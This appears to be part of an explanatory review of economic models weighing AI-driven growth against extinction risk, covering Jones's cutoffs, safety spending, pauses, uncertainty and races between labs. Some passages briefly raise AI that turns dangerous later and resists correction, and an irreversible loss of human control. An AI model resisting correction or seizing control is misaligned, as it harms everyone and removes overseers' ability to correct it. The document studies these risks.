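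Lashkari urges caution with these numbers because people are bad at judging small probabilities, overweight dangers that come easily to mind, and can answer differently depending on how a question is worded. He also quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who called the work part of a well-funded panic campaign, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, who complained that many questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. The 5% probably overstates the risk in Jones's models, because a permanent loss of power is not the same as everyone's death.

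Some more recent statements by individuals are starker. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as its designers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He said that current models pose little risk and that he worries about superintelligence built by AI systems that improve themselves. Hubinger knows the technology well, but this is one person's judgement, and people who fear extinction are more likely than others to take up his kind of work.

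We have to convert such numbers into annual risks to compare them with Jones's first model. A total risk of p spread evenly over T years is an annual risk of −log(1 − p)/T, so Hubinger's 10% over ten years is 1.05% a year. With 10% growth and γ = 2, a planner facing that risk would run the AI for about four years and accept a total risk of 4%. With 5% growth, the planner would never start. The survey's 5% had no deadline, so it could mean 0.5% a year if the danger lasts a decade or 0.05% a year if it lasts a century.

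If we treat each estimate as a single gamble, we can compare it directly with the second model's cutoffs. The survey's 5% is almost exactly the cutoff for γ = 2 with 10% growth, and above the cutoff with 5% growth. Hubinger's 10% is above both cutoffs, but well below the 29% cutoff that applies if AI also halves the death rate, and below the 35% cutoff for log utility.

Even this comparison favors AI too much, because Jones's δ is the risk if society adopts a transformative AI, while Hubinger's 10% also covers futures in which nobody builds superintelligence this decade. If the chance of building it were one in two and all the danger came from it, the risk if it were built would be 20%. The growth forecast should also assume that superintelligence is built, since the most dangerous futures are probably also the ones with the fastest growth. Jones starts from this link between growth and danger,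 and combining an average growth forecast with an average extinction estimate from a separate source loses it.

### Whose choice it is

Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people in exchange for growth, because v(c) rises with income. But v(c) rises with income only if the income elasticity of the VSL is above 1. With γ = 0.5, someone on half of average US consumption values a year of life at 7.7 years of their own consumption, compared with 6 for the average person, so they would be less willing to risk a year of AI for the same growth rate. With an elasticity of exactly 1, as Masterman and Viscusi found for poor countries, v(c) would be the same at every income, and rich and poor people would accept the same risk for the same growth rate.

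So a reader can't use the low estimates to argue that society should gamble more and also claim that the poor have a special reason to gamble. The comparisons between rich and poor countries that give an elasticity above 1 do support Jones here. But they don't show how the gains from AI would reach poor countries, and his models assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

Jones's warning that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person is also hard to reconcile with his formulas. Founders of AI companies are rich, and with γ = 2, someone who consumes ten times the US average values a year of life at 69 times the average annual consumption of their income group. That person should refuse any annual extinction risk above 0.14% in return for 10% growth. If founders accept more risk than the public, wealth isn't the reason. They may have an unusually low γ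 or expect to gain more than everyone else.

The second possibility does not require a difference in temperament. A founder with log utility and ten times the average consumption has a v of 8.3. If AI would raise that founder's consumption by 50% a year, the founder would accept an annual extinction risk of up to 6%, while the limit for an average person who gets 10% growth stays at 1.67%. In the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes the general point that AI labs do not take into account the risks they impose on everyone else, and suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety work.

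The behavior of people in the labs is weak evidence of how much risk they would choose. Hubinger puts the danger above 10% and still works at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company that same week, said its staff understand the stakes but continue because they expect someone less responsible to build the AI first. A person who believes this is comparing their own company building the AI with a rival building it, and may think their work lowers the total risk. Jones's planner doesn't face that choice, because the planner can leave the AI switched off.

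## Later models: delay, safety spending and uncertainty

The planner in Jones's model cannot make AI safer. Jones acknowledges this limitation in the working paper, noting that safety research can lower the risk and that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling. Later models let the planner wait or pay for safety work, and some no longer assume that anyone knows how large the risk is.

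### Waiting for a safer AI

In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post for effective altruists, Tom Houlden (2024) changes Jones's first model so that consumption grows at 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With γ = 1.01 (close to log utility), and with 10% growth and a 1% annual extinction risk while the AI runs, this change reduces the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 and the total extinction risk from 31% to 14%.

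We can see why by working out the stopping rule for log utility. If g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate, the planner stops when

v(c) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

AI now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and extinction also destroys the ordinary growth that would have followed. The discount rate cancelled out of Jones's version, but it matters here. The rule gives 15 years of AI at a discount rate of 4%, 10 years at 2%, and none at 1%.

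Houlden then tests a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause cuts the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises welfare by up to 3.27%, but only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In his other cases, the pause lowers welfare by around 0.4% because the gains from AI arrive later.

He also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with each year of waiting cutting the annual risk by 10% or 20%. His first results suggested that planners with sharply curved utility should never pause. In August 2025 he reported a coding error that had made the program settle on a local optimum instead of the best one. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the first version missed. His estimated losses from a six-month pause may need revising too, since a planner who gains from a long pause would normally gain from its first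 six months.

Waiting is also better in Jones's second model. Suppose a planner with γ = 2 faces a one-time risk of 4.9%, the cutoff for 10% growth without longer lives, and the risk falls by 10% a year while society waits. By Jones's formula, the planner should wait about 14 years, until the risk is 1.2%, which raises expected welfare by 2%. Some delay is better than immediate adoption whenever the risk is above about 1.6%. The cutoff δ* compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it is too high if society could adopt AI later.

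Bostrom's focus on people now alive leads him to accept very high risks, but in many of his settings the best plan is still to develop powerful AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody makes AI safer, as long as people learn how dangerous it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity but may cause irreversible harm. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

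An example with Jones's numbers shows how valuable information can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a one-time extinction risk of 9.8%. With γ = 2, adopting it today gives an expected welfare of 325, the same as never adopting it. If five years of research would reveal which kind of AI it is, waiting raises expected welfare to 332, because the planner loses little by starting five years late and avoids the dangerous AI. But this depends on tests or small accidents revealing the danger before an extinction occurs.

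### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that someone will build AI and asks what people should pay to make it less dangerous. He values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this amount is at least 5% of GDP a year. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

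How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works, and here Jones has to guess. His baseline has a 1% extinction risk that arrives in ten years. Half of that risk is unavoidable, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves what remains of the other half:

extinction risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^X

where X is total spending in years of GDP. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, the best share is 5.9%. If society also counts one future generation the size of today's population, it is 29.5%.

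Jones then runs 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2% and using a wide range of guesses about how effectively safety spending reduces it. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

These shares look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and lowers the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model seems to include the cost of one year's spending but the risk reduction from ten years' spending.

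If we count all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend on safety in the baseline is zero, since even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, the best share is about 8% of GDP. Spending is also worthwhile at Jones's original 1% risk if we count one future generation, and the best share is then 2.7% of GDP.

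Jones's August 2025 slides repeat his earlier results, but they end with the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP on safety, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he recommended at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion.

Lashkari doubts the comparison with Covid-19 because the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. The virus was plainly killing people, and the cost of fighting it was fairly clear. He suggests another comparison, climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP.

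Lashkari also questions whether safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect development. The pandemic example supports him, since most of that 4% of GDP was economic activity that people gave up to avoid infection, which is closer to slowing AI down than to funding research. Total investment in AI was only about 1% of US GDP when he wrote, so it is hard to see how safety researchers could have used 15.8%.

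### Extinction that comes later

Jones treats the danger from AI as a one-time risk, but an AI whose goals suit people at first could become dangerous later if circumstances change and it resists correction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) includes this possibility in a model where AI takes over the main economic decisions. Its baseline has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year.

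Their planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction would come 50 years after the takeover, the limit rises to 1.2%, and if it is at least 196 years away, the planner accepts certain extinction. These limits differ mainly because of discounting. At 3% a year, a loss 50 years away counts for 22% of the same loss today, and a loss 196 years away counts for 0.28%. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

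The 0.28% is far below Jones's cutoffs, even though γ is only 1.5. The main reason is that the model sets a very low consumption level at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the utility that consumption can provide, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure is 6 years, based on what people pay for safety.

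Putting Jones's 6 into Growiec and Prettner's formulas, and changing nothing else, gives very different limits:

| Limit the planner accepts | Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate extinction | 0.28% | 16% |
| Chance of extinction after 50 years | 1.2% | 68% |
| Earliest date for certain extinction | 196 years | 63 years |

Growiec and Prettner describe γ = 1.5 as realistic, but γ alone doesn't make their planner so cautious. The right-hand column is the better guide for a reader who accepts the usual value of a statistical life.

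They also ask how much consumption people would give up to remove the danger entirely. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Adding a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later raises this to 93.9%. These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in seven years, so losing seven-eighths of it is like starting the boom seven years late. With 5% growth, the planner would still give up 71% to avoid the immediate risk.

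Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their prices measure how much safety is worth, but not how effectively spending would improve it, which Jones had to guess.

### Whether slower growth is safer

Jones compares AI with a future in which the economy grows 2% a year and humanity faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, think this makes halting technological development look safer than it is. If existing technology already carries some danger, a society that stops developing will face that danger every year until it is destroyed.

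Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. Suppose humanity needs ten years to get through a stage with a 1% annual risk. The total risk is 9.5%, but it falls to 4.9% if progress is twice as fast. Wealth also lowers risk, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that risk can therefore rise as technology advances and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve for pollution.

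Suppose, in Jones's second model, that the world without AI has a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes, and that AI would eliminate that risk. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff for adopting AI almost doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%. If AI leaves the other risks unchanged, the cutoff stays at about 5%.

The argument is weaker for risks that come from each new technological step than for risks that come from time spent at a given level of technology. If training a powerful AI carries a 5% chance of disaster, training it sooner doesn't make it safer. Jones's one-time risk is of this kind. The effect of speed also depends on which technologies speed up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and this eliminates humanity's chance of survival. A race to build AI before safety research is ready looks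 a lot like that example.

In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a poor one for rushing the most dangerous technology ahead of the rest.

### When nobody knows the odds

Jones's planner uses a single probability of extinction. Lashkari suggests considering a planner who has a range of plausible probabilities and chooses the action with the best outcome in the worst case. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

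In Jones's second model, a planner who guards against the worst case keeps the same cutoff but compares it with the highest plausible risk instead of the average. Suppose estimates of extinction risk run from 1% to 20% and average 4%. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff is 4.9%, so a planner who uses the average adopts AI, while one who guards against the worst case refuses. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff is 29% and both planners adopt AI.

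Guarding against the worst case doesn't always mean spending more on safety. The worst case includes a high risk of extinction, which favours spending, but also safety research that doesn't work. If such a planner thinks the research might be useless, they spend nothing on it. The decision also depends on who chooses which probabilities count as plausible, since one sufficiently pessimistic estimate is enough to rule out AI.

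Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who must set rules before knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake.

Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. In the main calibration, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the calibration assumes, no plan can satisfy both limits.

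One plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and then follows its original development schedule. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after that year development needs only an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the rest continue to work on safety. The plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

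This describes a pause more usefully than a fixed cut in risk does, because it includes what the lab does with the time. But the 75% is one group's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan also assumes that the lab obeys the rules.

### When there is no planner

All these models are about what a single decision-maker should do for everyone, but in practice competing companies and governments decide. Jones described the labs' situation to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab keeps racing because it expects its rivals to, and all end up worse off.

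Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar result for ordinary firms, which adopt a dangerous technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner worry about risk-tolerant entrepreneurs, and they add that political leaders may also be among the few people who make the choice for everyone. The choice would then depend on the γ of those few people rather than the public's.

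Governments have a similar problem with safety spending. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counts only its own citizens ignores 96% of the lives its spending might save. Besides the tax on AI chips he proposed elsewhere, Jones suggests international agreements like those that control nuclear weapons. He admits that AI may be harder to contain if billions of people can use it.

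Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in Australia's government, cited both Jones's 2024 paper and his spending paper in a May 2026 lecture, published on the Treasury's website as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh used them to argue that governments should ask how a new technology changes the risk of extinction, as well as how it affects jobs and growth. He did not propose an acceptable level of risk, and said that he was not advocating a single policy.

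Leigh also said that Jones's baseline implies spending above 8% of GDP, but that figure is the average of the simulations, and the baseline figure is 15.8%. Both depend on the same doubtful accounting of costs, so a government would need to redo the calculation before setting a safety budget.
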